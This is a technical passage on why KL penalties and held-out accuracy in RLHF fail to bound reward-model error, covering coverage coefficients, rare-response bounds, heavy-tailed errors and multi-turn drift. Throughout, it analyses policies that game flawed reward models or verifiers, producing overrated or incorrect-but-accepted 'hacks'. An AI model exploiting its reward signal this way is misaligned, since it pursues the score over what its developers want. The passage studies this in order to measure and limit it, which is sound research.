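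The full theorem adds two other sources of error: evaluating the policy on a finite number of prompts and responses, and clipping extreme log ratios when computing the KL penalty. Scoring more of the policy's responses reduces only the sampling error. If the reward model overrates A, scoring more responses gives a more precise estimate of the wrong value. The KL penalty is the same in the objectives with the learned and true rewards, so it cancels out of the reward error and affects that error only through the policy it produces.

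According to Tang and colleagues, more preference labels can improve the reward model where it already has data, and labels on responses closer to the policy's can lower the coverage coefficient. Their analysis doesn't cover how to divide a labeling budget between these two uses.

### Coverage works in one direction

Some mismatches are far more dangerous than others because the ratio π/ν has the data distribution, ν, in its denominator. Suppose a narrow distribution gives A a probability of 0.0001 and a broad one gives it 0.20. The ratio at A is 2,000 if ν is the narrow distribution and π the broad one, but only 0.0005 if they are swapped.

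| Validation data | Policy | Largest density ratio | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | Narrow | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Narrow | Broad | 2,000 | 20.0 |

Broad validation data cover everything the narrow policy produces. A fifth of the data concern responses that this policy almost never produces, which is wasteful but does little harm. When the validation data are narrow, they contain almost no examples of the kind of response that makes up a fifth of the broad policy's output. The same reasoning applies to the feedback distribution μ, whose breadth determines what the reward model could learn.

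Drawing validation responses from many sources can leave too few from the reference policy to test the reward model on them. If the reference wrote 3% of a 2,000-response validation set, only 60 responses came from it. Suppose the reward model is right 80% of the time on the other sources and no better than chance on the reference. Its overall accuracy would still be about 79%, which would not suggest a problem, but reporting accuracy separately for each source would reveal it. Pooling many models also doesn't guarantee breadth, since 17 models can all fail to write something that the reference writes often.

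The data also need to cover the policy that training will produce, so an exact match with the reference isn't ideal either. In the worked example, validation data drawn from the reference would give the final policy a coefficient of 1.21, while data with 20% of responses in A would give it 1.0. This supports Stiennon and colleagues' decision to include best-of-n and PPO samples in their comparisons, which made the data less like the reference but more like the policies that optimization produces. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph that covers preference training for image generators, gives similar advice: the reward model's loss doesn't require pairs from the reference, but pairs from models close to the intended policy can make the reward more reliable where training will use it.

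### New prompts do not register in the KL

So far the prompts have been the same everywhere. When they differ, Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of two others. With ν as the starting distribution, and ν(x) as its distribution of prompts, these are

C_prompt = √(average over ν(x) of [ρ(x)/ν(x)]²)

C_policy = the largest value, over prompts x, of √(average over ν(y|x) of [π(y|x)/ν(y|x)]²)

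Here ρ is the distribution of prompts the policy trains on. The first coefficient depends only on the prompts, and the second depends only on the responses to them.

Suppose medical questions make up 1% of the validation prompts and 20% of the training prompts, and the prompts don't otherwise differ. Then ρ/ν is 20 for medical questions and about 0.81 for the rest, and C_prompt is 2.16. If the policy, the reference and the validation sources all respond to each prompt identically, C_policy is 1 and the KL from the reference is zero. The bound on the mean error is still 2.16 times what it would be with matching prompts.

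The KL penalty does not measure the difference between the training prompts and the validation prompts, because it compares the probabilities that the policy and the reference give to a response to the same prompt. The ratio of the joint probabilities of prompt and response is ρ(x)π(y|x) over ρ(x)π_ref(y|x), so the prompt distribution ρ(x) cancels. The KL between the training prompts and the validation prompts is 0.43 nats in this example, but it is not part of the penalty, so changing β cannot affect it.

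A reward model's error on a new medical question is harmless if it adds the same amount to the score of every answer, because the optimal policy only chooses among answers to the same question. The danger is that the reward model ranks the answers wrongly. For example, it might learn from general questions that people like short, confident answers, then apply that preference to questions about drug doses, where a good answer might need several qualifications. It would then have been tested thoroughly on short, confident answers, but not on such answers to questions about drug doses.

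Prompt coverage is also asymmetric. InstructGPT's feedback prompts were 80% from customers, and its later training used customer prompts alone. If the customer prompts had the same distribution in both stages, C_prompt relative to the feedback data was just 1.12. If the two sets of prompts had been swapped, the feedback data would have contained none of the labelers' prompts, and the coefficient would have been infinite.

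Tang and colleagues point out that the two kinds of shift have different causes and need different remedies. C_prompt stays the same throughout training if the prompts do, so developers can check it in advance. Comparing two sets of prompts by topic also requires no raters. But developers can't check every prompt. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that the possible prompts for a language model include every conceivable context, which severely tests its ability to generalize. In practice, developers have to compare categories of prompts and hope the reward model behaves similarly within each one.

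### In tasks with many turns, the policy changes its own prompts

In a conversation or a task with tools, the prompt for each of the policy's actions is the text so far, which depends on its earlier actions. The policy can therefore create a prompt mismatch that did not exist when training started.

Much of this new text comes from outside the policy. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which tool outputs and other observations enter as fixed context and the policy's loss excludes them. An error message that no validation example contained adds nothing to the KL by itself, because the KL measures only how differently the policy and the reference respond to it.

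Small differences in behavior can also add up. Suppose an agent takes up to 100 steps, and at each one it may enter an unrecoverable state, such as having deleted a file it needs. The reference enters such a state with probability 0.001 per step and the policy with probability 0.01, and they otherwise behave identically. The KL at each step before the deletion is 0.014 nats. Over 100 steps, the reference enters the unrecoverable state 10% of the time and the policy 63% of the time. The KL for the whole episode, summed over the steps, is 0.89 nats, but a developer who monitors only the average per step would see less than 0.01 nats.

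The same arithmetic limits what a per-token cap can do. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the KL between two versions of a policy over a whole turn can reach the per-token cap times the maximum number of tokens, so a cap of 0.001 nats allows up to 2 nats over 2,000 tokens. *SAT* (2026), which trains teams of language models, bounds how much the states that two policies visit can differ when their KL in each state is at most δ. The bound is 2γ/(1 − γ) × √(δ/2), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later steps more weight as it increases. The multiplier in front of the square root rises from 18 when γ is 0.9 to 198 when γ is 0.99.

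Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether this matters by comparing two kinds of penalty. The usual kind compares the actions two policies would take in the same state. The alternative compares their occupancy measures, which are how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Occupancy measures are impossible to compute directly in complex environments, so the team trained a second network to tell the two policies' states and actions apart and used its output to estimate the density ratio.

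One of their environments simulates patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward tracks the patient's health, while the proxy prioritizes reducing the cost of insulin. A policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy (their term for the reference) at every step, so the two policies' actions stay close. The shortfall accumulates, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The other two simulators in the table below model setting lockdown levels during a pandemic and controlling a few autonomous cars in traffic. The figures are median true rewards over five runs with the best penalty coefficient, and values closer to zero are better.

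| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Traffic (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | −2.28 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | −57.38 |
| Proxy, KL between actions | −73.4 | −12.20 | −1.33 |
| Proxy, KL between occupancy measures | −48.9 | −11.73 | −1.25 |
| True reward | −43.4 | −2.65 | −0.93 |

In the glucose environment, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but didn't improve on the base policy, while the penalty on occupancy measures achieved most of the possible gain. The difference between the penalties was small in the other two environments. The advantage of the occupancy penalty seems to depend a lot on whether small changes in action accumulate, as they do with insulin.

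Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that a penalty on actions can fail. For KL and a broad family of similar divergences, with any increasing function applied to the penalty, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalized objective but earns less true reward than the base policy. This worst-case result doesn't establish how common such tasks are. Single-turn RLHF avoids the problem because the whole response counts as one action, which makes penalties on actions and on occupancy measures equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the two penalties to differ once developers trained language models on long conversations and tool use.

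Recent measurements suggest that language model agents move far from their base model through small steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a trained agent with its base model on tasks in a computer terminal. The base model gave the trained agent's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own, with an average negative log probability of 12.20 against 10.25. Over whole successful attempts, though, the log ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228 for the trained agent's attempts and 26 for the base model's. This ratio is not directly comparable with the per-action figures, because it includes the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. The rewards came from a program that checks the outcome, so the experiment shows how far an agent can move but not how a learned reward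 model would have scored it.

Differences can accumulate in the same way over a long response. In *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the probability ratio for single tokens stayed fairly steady along a response, while the ratio for all the preceding text drifted away from 1. They measured the drift from the policy that generated the training samples, which is usually much closer to the policy being trained than the KL reference is. In their theory, they assume that the tokens' log ratios are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², which makes χ² after t tokens equal to exp(tσ²) − 1. If σ is 0.1, the coverage coefficient grows from 1.6 after 100 tokens to 148 after 1,000, while the KL grows only from 0.5 to 5 nats.

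Penalizing occupancy measures does not remove the need to test the reward model on the reference's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a policy's improvement in true reward over the base policy is at least

(1/r) × [improvement in proxy reward − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Improvements are measured in standard deviations, and χ² compares the policy's occupancy measure with the base policy's. If r is 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true reward must improve whenever the proxy improves by more than 0.44 standard deviations. But r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. A correlation of 0.9 measured on validation data from other models, or on single-turn conversations when the base policy works over many turns, can't be used as r.

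## How a small KL can still reach rarely sampled responses

The KL penalty can fail even without a mismatch. Suppose raters judged samples from the reference and developers validated the reward model on more of them, so that μ, ν and π_ref are identical. The developers have a good estimate of the reward model's typical error on the reference's responses. They still know almost nothing about the reward model's error on a kind of response that the reference produces once in a million samples, because a validation set of 2,000 has a 99.8% chance of containing none. A policy can produce such responses often while its KL from the reference stays small.

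### A bound on the probability of rare responses

Let A be any class of responses, such as those the reward model overrates. Ignoring every difference between the two policies except how often they write a response in A can only lower the KL, so

KL(π‖π_ref) ≥ π(A) log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] + (1 − π(A)) log[(1 − π(A))/(1 − π_ref(A))]

Splitting each logarithm of a ratio into two gives four terms. The two that involve only π(A) add up to at least −log 2, a minimum they reach when π(A) is one half. The term with log(1 − π_ref(A)) is never negative, so dropping it keeps the inequality true. What remains is KL ≥ π(A) log[1/π_ref(A)] − log 2, or

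π(A) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log[1/π_ref(A)]

The table applies this to a class that the reference writes once in a million samples. The third column solves the first inequality exactly.

| KL from the reference (nats) | Bound on π(A) | Largest possible π(A) | Increase over the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.012 | 12,000 times |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.095 | 95,000 times |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 760,000 times |

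The bound falls only logarithmically as A becomes rarer under the reference policy. If the reference produced A once in a billion samples, the bound at 1 nat would fall by just a third, to 0.08.

A policy reaches the largest possible values by multiplying the probability of every response in A by one factor and reducing the probabilities of all other responses by another. This policy is the exact optimum of the standard objective when the reward model overrates all of A by the same amount and scores all other responses equally. With β at 0.02, the usual value for InstructGPT, overrating A by 0.23 is enough to raise it from one in a million outputs to 9.5%. A lead of 0.23 is small and corresponds to a win probability of only 56% under the Bradley–Terry model.

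A real training run might never get there. PPO reinforces only the responses it samples, and two million samples from the reference would contain about two from A. But the policy's parameters are shared across responses, so rewarding a common response that resembles those in A can make responses in A more likely before any of them are sampled. The bound describes what a KL limit permits, but how far a run goes within that limit depends on how training proceeds.

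Language models often move much further from the reference policy than the table assumes. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nine training methods reached their best gold reward between 27 and 45 nats from the initial policy, measured over whole responses. Song and colleagues measured 27 to 69 nats for their summarization policies. At 27 nats, the bound is below 1 only for classes of responses that the reference policy produces less than about once in a trillion samples.

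### Why the reference's own error rate matters

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects each response, for example by running unit tests. Like a reward model, a verifier can make mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) defines a hack as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, and works out how much a KL penalty limits hacks.

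Their argument has two steps. They first model training as idealized gradient ascent, which never lowers the penalized objective. The acceptance rate can't exceed 1, so a policy that starts at the reference with acceptance rate p₀ always satisfies

KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

They then apply Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how much the probability of any event can differ between two distributions. With H as the set of hacks,

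|π(H) − π_ref(H)| ≤ √(KL/2)

If the reference hacks 1% of the time and the KL is 0.02 nats, the policy hacks at most 11% of the time. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100%, so it no longer limits the hack rate. Moya and colleagues conclude that the bound guarantees few hacks only when the KL and the reference's hack rate are both small.

The logarithmic bound has the same limitation. When hacks are very rare under the reference, it stays informative at larger KLs than Pinsker's inequality does. But if 1% of the reference's responses are hacks, it allows the policy a hack rate of up to 37% at 1 nat, and from 4 nats it sets no limit. Guaranteeing a small enough KL also requires a large β. If the verifier accepts 40% of the reference's responses, the first inequality guarantees a KL of at most 0.02 nats only when β is at least 30. With β at 0.02, it guarantees only that the KL is at most 30 nats.

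Moya and colleagues add that the penalty limits the size of the change without controlling its direction. If all the correct responses among those accepted were relabeled as hacks, and all the hacks as correct, the verifier's decisions, the policy, the reference and the KL between them would stay the same, so training would proceed identically. Any update that reduces hacks under one labeling reduces correct responses under the other. No penalty computed from these quantities can therefore guarantee fewer hacks without risking fewer correct answers. This argument requires both labelings to be possible, and knowledge of what correct answers look like can rule one out. The remedy Moya and colleagues propose gets such knowledge from audits, which reveal which of the accepted responses they check are correct.

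### Density ratios inside a KL ball

Both bounds so far concern how often a policy writes a class of responses. A guarantee about the policy's quality also needs the density ratio, because the ratio determines how much an error measured on the reference's responses can grow. Song and colleagues therefore introduce a condition they call local KL-ball coverage. The KL ball is the set of all policies whose average KL from the reference is at most ε. The condition holds with constant C_ε if every policy in the ball satisfies

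π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C_ε for every prompt x and response y

This condition is weaker than the global coverage they show offline methods need, which applies to all policies, no matter how far from the reference.

Under this condition, if the reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is at most δ, PPO-style training provably produces a policy that falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times C_ε√δ. Here ε is 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. The proof covers only the case where the reward model was trained on the reference policy's responses.

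The guarantee weakens as C_ε grows, and Song and colleagues remark that C_ε can be enormous. The density ratio can be as large as exp(ε/π(y|x)), which grows exponentially as the KL limit rises or as the response's share of the policy's output falls. At 0.1 nats, this formula gives a ratio of about 22,000 for a response that makes up 1% of the output. The exact ratio is about 60,000, because the policy also produces every other response slightly less often, which lowers the KL a little and leaves more of the limit for this response.

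| Response's share of the policy's output | Largest ratio to the reference at 0.1 nats |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 7 × 10⁴³ |

The reference would produce the response in the middle row about once in six million samples. The last row shows why a KL limit can't bound the density ratio. A response can be arbitrarily rare under the reference and still fit within the limit, provided the policy gives it a small enough probability. Song and colleagues conjecture that this makes KL too weak to produce pessimism, the cautious treatment of poorly covered responses that would allow a guarantee under weaker assumptions.

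The effect of a response with a 0.1% share depends on the size of the reward model's error on it. If the model's errors never exceed 5, the response adds at most 0.005 to the mean error. The danger is greater when errors have no practical limit. Song and colleagues assume bounded scores in their theorem and point out that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during training.

### When the error is heavy-tailed

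Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x), the probability of exceeding x, shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that e^(ax) P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, some policy has a mean proxy reward as high as one likes and a KL as close to zero as one likes. To build it, choose a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding t to c/t, for some constant c. Responses above the threshold score more than t, so they add at least about c to the mean. The KL is roughly

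(c/t) × log[(c/t)/P(U > t)]

The logarithm grows as the threshold rises, but under a heavy tail it grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks to zero.

Suppose all responses are equally good and the error X has the tail P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, so the mean error under the reference is 1.5. With c = 10, the mean error rises by about 15 in every row of the table below. The last column shows the same calculation for an exponential tail, P(X > x) = e^(−x), where the mean error rises by 10.

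| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t | KL with the power law (nats) | KL with the exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02 | 10.0 |

With the power law, the same increase in error requires less KL divergence as the policy concentrates on rarer and more extreme responses, while with the exponential tail the required KL stays near 10 nats.

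The construction works for language models because a model generates its response one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts therefore corresponds to some policy. If the true utility is light-tailed, it can't rise much at a small KL, so nearly all the gain in proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

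The general inequality behind the event bound helps explain why the tail matters. For any nonnegative error h and any λ > 0,

average of h over π ≤ (1/λ) × [KL(π‖π_ref) + log(average of e^(λh) over π_ref)]

Setting h to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, with λ = log[1/π_ref(A)], gives the earlier bound almost exactly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the inequality to justify trusting the reward model less as the KL grows. If h is heavy-tailed, the average of e^(λh) is infinite for every λ, so the right-hand side is infinite even when the KL is zero.

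Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed, limiting the KL also limits the mean error, which returns to its value under the reference policy as the KL goes to zero. They also prove that if the true utility V and the error X are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true utility grows without limit as β shrinks.

The second result depends heavily on the error being independent of the true utility, V. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The reward model is then unbiased at every value of V, but the most extreme scores come almost entirely from responses with V between −1 and 1. Selecting ever higher scores therefore can't raise the average true utility above about 1. Kwa and colleagues think that real errors and utility probably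 aren't independent, and that this is why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

They also doubt that ordinary training would always find the policies in their construction. With a fixed β, they think the reward and the KL would more likely both keep growing, so true utility could still improve. They are more worried about runs that cap the KL or adjust β to hold it near a target. In those runs, once the proxy reward is large, the policy can raise it further by hacking more severely while quality declines. Bounding the reward prevents the extreme case, but it can introduce other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent should account for rare, enormous losses, and clipping its reward would hide them.

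### Are reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, which are closer to what a policy would write. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed for the Pythia model on random tokens and for Starling on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail.

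This is decent evidence about ordinary samples but weak evidence about rare ones, because a set of 16,000 texts contains little information about anything rarer than one in 16,000. The first row of the power-law table uses responses that occur once in a million. The tests also measured the reward rather than the error, and the reward's tail usually, but not always, reflects the error's tail.

To probe further, the team searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. The best sequence scored 2.2377, against a base reward of 0.3329 for Llama's usual output. Its log probability under Llama was −1,339.70. They then considered a policy that writes this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama:

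KL ≈ 0.01 × (log 0.01 + 1,339.70) = 13.35 nats

gain in reward ≈ 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) = 0.019

The paper reports a gain of 0.02571, which is the sum of the two rewards rather than their difference. Either the subtraction is wrong or the base reward should have been negative. Either way, a gain of about 0.02 is very little for a KL of 13 nats. Keeping only the highest-scoring 1.6 samples per million would have the same KL and, according to Kwa and colleagues, would raise the reward far more.

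This example also shows that the penalty works well against individual strings of gibberish, which are so improbable that even a moderate KL keeps them rare. For a response with a log probability of −1,339.70, the event bound at 13.35 nats allows at most 1.05% of outputs, so the policy is already near the limit. But a broad class of fluent responses, such as those that falsely claim to have checked a source, can easily have a probability of one in a million, and the same KL would allow that class to make up almost all of the policy's outputs.

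Later work has mostly agreed about the tails of open reward models but has looked for a stronger penalty than KL. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) say that common open models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts, so they created heavy-tailed rewards artificially for some experiments. They replace KL with the Rényi divergence, which raises the density ratio to a power α > 1 before averaging, making it more sensitive to large ratios. When α = 2, it equals log(1 + χ²), which is twice the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. In the three rows of the power-law table, the α = 2 divergence rises from 9.2 to 11.5 to 13.8 while the KL falls toward zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence limits the increase in proxy reward for a family of heavy-tailed distributions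 whose tails are lighter than a power law. In their experiments, higher-order Rényi penalties kept the proxy and gold rewards better aligned than KL did.

### Averaging over prompts hides large departures

In RLHF, the KL that developers usually report is an average over prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could mean 0.1 nats on every prompt, or 10 nats on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest. For a class of responses that the reference writes once in a million samples, the two cases allow:

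| How the policy departs from the reference | Average KL (nats) | Largest share on affected prompts | Largest share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats on every prompt | 0.1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 10 nats on 1% of prompts | 0.1 | 76% | 0.76% |

The overall shares are similar, but the second policy could give a bad answer to three quarters of the questions about, say, one family of drugs.

The standard objective tends to produce this kind of concentration. Its exact solution treats each prompt separately, with the same β. When the departure from the reference policy is small, the KL on a prompt is approximately the variance of the reward model's scores on that prompt divided by 2β². A prompt whose scores are ten times as spread out therefore gets about 100 times the KL. The spread might be wide because some responses really are much better than others, or because the reward model is making large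 errors on that prompt, but the penalty is the same either way. Adjusting β to hold the average KL at a target doesn't prevent the concentration, because every prompt still has the same β.

Averaging also makes Song and colleagues' condition harder to satisfy than it appears. They limit the average KL across prompts but require the density ratio to stay below C_ε on every prompt. If a prompt has probability 1/1000, a policy with an average KL of 0.1 nats can have a KL of 100 nats on that prompt. It could then always give a response that the reference would write with probability e^(−100).

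Zhang and colleagues instead state the KL limit separately for each prompt, which rules out this kind of concentration. A developer can get some of the benefit by reporting the KL for each category of prompt and its highest values. Neither the per-prompt limit nor the reporting removes the original problem, because the event bound and the 60,000-fold ratio both apply to a single prompt.

Reward tails can also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) estimates the tail for each prompt and uses it to decide how aggressively to pick from a set of sampled responses. The paper rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so a heavy tail means that many responses score near the maximum, unlike the unbounded errors that Kwa and colleagues study. Its theory favors picking the top-scoring response, as best-of-n does, when the tail is light, and spreading the choice more cautiously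 when it is heavy. This adaptive rule did better than fixed ones across tests of math, multiple-choice reasoning and human preference, which suggests that one level of caution doesn't suit every prompt.

### Limiting the damage without repairing the reward

The KL penalty is easy to apply because it uses probabilities from a model the developers already have. It needs no new labels and no knowledge of where the reward model is wrong. It heavily penalizes individual strings of gibberish, and when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, it limits how much the mean error can grow.

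*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) provides direct evidence that the KL penalty helps when the reward model is easy to exploit. With an ordinary reward model, policies trained with the penalty did much better than those trained without it. The researchers then fine-tuned the reward model to stop it from overestimating unfamiliar responses. With the new reward model, policies trained without the penalty did better.

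The main objection is that a policy held near the reference is still optimizing the wrong thing. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this for a verifier that makes random mistakes. It defines J as the verifier's acceptance rate for correct responses minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones. Without a KL penalty, the model predicts that the policy's error rate falls to zero when J is positive and rises to one when J is negative. With the penalty, the error rate settles between the reference's rate and zero if J is positive, and between the reference's rate and one if J is negative. A larger β moves it closer to the reference's rate but never past it.

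Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python without a KL penalty. Accuracy rose by 8 percentage points with a perfect verifier and by 5.8 points when J was 0.7, but fell from about 13% to 0.16% when J was −0.1. A KL penalty would probably have prevented most of that collapse, but they write that it "cannot turn a net-misleading verifier into a learning signal".

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests several ways of correcting the reward instead. Three of them, trained without a KL penalty, reached their best gold reward at a KL of 32 to 34 nats from the starting policy. A method that hedges against regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best one in hindsight, improved the gold reward by 1.43. Averaging several reward models improved it by 0.94, and planning for the worst plausible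 reward improved it by 0.79. The KL values were almost equal even though one policy had improved nearly twice as much as another. The policy had only half a billion parameters and the gold reward came from another model, so the exact ranking may not carry over to larger systems.

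## What held-out accuracy predicts about training with a reward model

Developers usually know a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses that people have already ranked, but rarely its error on the policy they are about to train. Experiments so far suggest that this accuracy is good for rejecting bad reward models but a poor guide to which of the good ones will produce the best policy. In one set of training runs, the reward model with the highest benchmark score barely improved the policy.

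### What held-out splits and benchmarks measure

A held-out split shares its raters, prompts and response sources with the training data, so accuracy on it measures how well the reward model predicts those raters' choices on new draws from μ. A public benchmark gives everyone the same prompts, responses and correct rankings, so developers can use it to compare reward models trained on different data, which they can't do with private held-out splits.

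Held-out data contains no responses from the policy in training, because that policy did not exist when people assembled the data. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that reinforcement learning applies the reward model only to the training prompts and the current policy's outputs. If either differs much from the benchmark data, accuracy on the benchmark can mislead. Even when people collect feedback on the initial policy's responses, the reward model typically fits the policy's outputs best only at the first training step, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

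Accuracy also gives every pair the same weight, however large the error. In the earlier example, the reward model overrated footnoted answers by 5 points, but those answers made up only one in 10,000 validation responses. Only about 0.02% of random validation pairs would contain one, so the error could lower accuracy by at most about 0.02 percentage points. In the bound that Tang and colleagues prove, validation data help estimate only the factor for the error under ν. The coverage coefficient, which was 20 in the footnote example, depends on the policy.

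### Accuracy when prompts or responses change

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, made an early attempt to separate the two kinds of shift. They tested a small open reward model on summarization comparisons collected by Stiennon and colleagues, after machine-translating the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between the reward model's confidence in its choices and how often those choices were right.

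| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Changing the responses lowered accuracy more than three times as much as changing the prompts did. In another test, LeVine and colleagues replaced, inserted or deleted random words, and even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. A reward model that can still pick the better summary when the post is nonsense is probably judging the summary mostly on its own, so it may miss whether the summary fits the post.

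The word changes also showed that moderate shifts in the responses can be worse for calibration than extreme ones. As the responses became slightly garbled, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence. Its confidence fell to match its accuracy only when the responses were badly garbled. A policy in training changes gradually and stays fluent, so its responses are more likely to be in the range where the reward model is overconfident.

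LeVine and colleagues also tried to detect unfamiliar responses from the reward model's scores alone, treating low scores as a sign of unfamiliarity. Given one translated and one English example, the method picked out the translated one 73% of the time when the summaries were translated and 63% when the posts were. It would work poorly during reinforcement learning, which produces responses with high scores, because it would classify overrated responses as especially familiar.

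In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) used larger models and more realistic shifts. They compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy, β log(π/π_ref). The two were about equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, where the ordinary reward model was ahead in 52% of experiments. On other datasets it was ahead in 95%. The implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most, while the ordinary reward models' accuracy fell less.

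Their controlled tests shifted the prompts from Reddit posts to news articles, and the responses from UltraFeedback's to those of two Llama 3 models. The ordinary reward model did better than the implicit reward under both shifts. Although the two had looked equally good on held-out data, they gave different results when used to label new responses for two more rounds of DPO. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 reached 13.9% with the ordinary reward model and 11.1% with the implicit reward.

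Razin and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the mismatch between μ and π_ref. Their initial policy was a supervised version of Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and the gold reward was ArmoRM, an open reward model. They trained five reward models on the same UltraFeedback prompts. For some share of the prompts, they replaced UltraFeedback's responses with pairs sampled from the initial policy. They used ArmoRM to label all the pairs.

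| Prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model in the last row has the highest accuracy on a held-out split of UltraFeedback and the lowest on the policy's responses. The gap is 17.5 points, but the mismatch explains less than half of it. Even the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own pairs reaches only 66.0% on them, probably because two samples from one small model are often about equally good. The remaining 7.3 points are lost by training on other models' responses. Using the policy's own pairs for half of the prompts recovers 5.3 of those points and barely lowers accuracy on UltraFeedback. A developer therefore doesn't need μ to equal π_ref, as long as enough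 of the responses in μ come from π_ref.

### How well reward models generalize

Reward models sometimes lose much more accuracy than this. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models built on LLaMA under 69 distribution shifts and found that they generalized "remarkably well" across the extreme ones, partly because they tended to give higher scores to text to which a language model assigns high probability. This shortcut often works because good answers tend to be fluent, but it is little help in ranking the outputs of a trained policy, nearly all of which are fluent. On six of 15 shifts designed to expose specific failures, even methods meant to improve generalization performed near chance or worse.

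Training on responses from many sources can help a reward model generalize. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained reward models on responses from a large, varied pool of language models. Each training example had two responses from one language model and one from another, and the reward model learned to score the matching pair higher, which requires no human labels. The team then fine-tuned the reward models on responses that people had ranked. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 81.0% preference accuracy on science and technical questions and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for the best earlier reward models.

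The reward model also worked as a training signal for policies from several families, raising Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.4% to 56.3%. Unlike an ordinary reward model, it is given a good answer to the same prompt when it scores a response, and some of the gain probably comes from that extra information. Still, the results are a strong counterexample to the idea that a reward model is useless on responses from models outside its training data.

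### RewardBench 2 and 17 PPO runs

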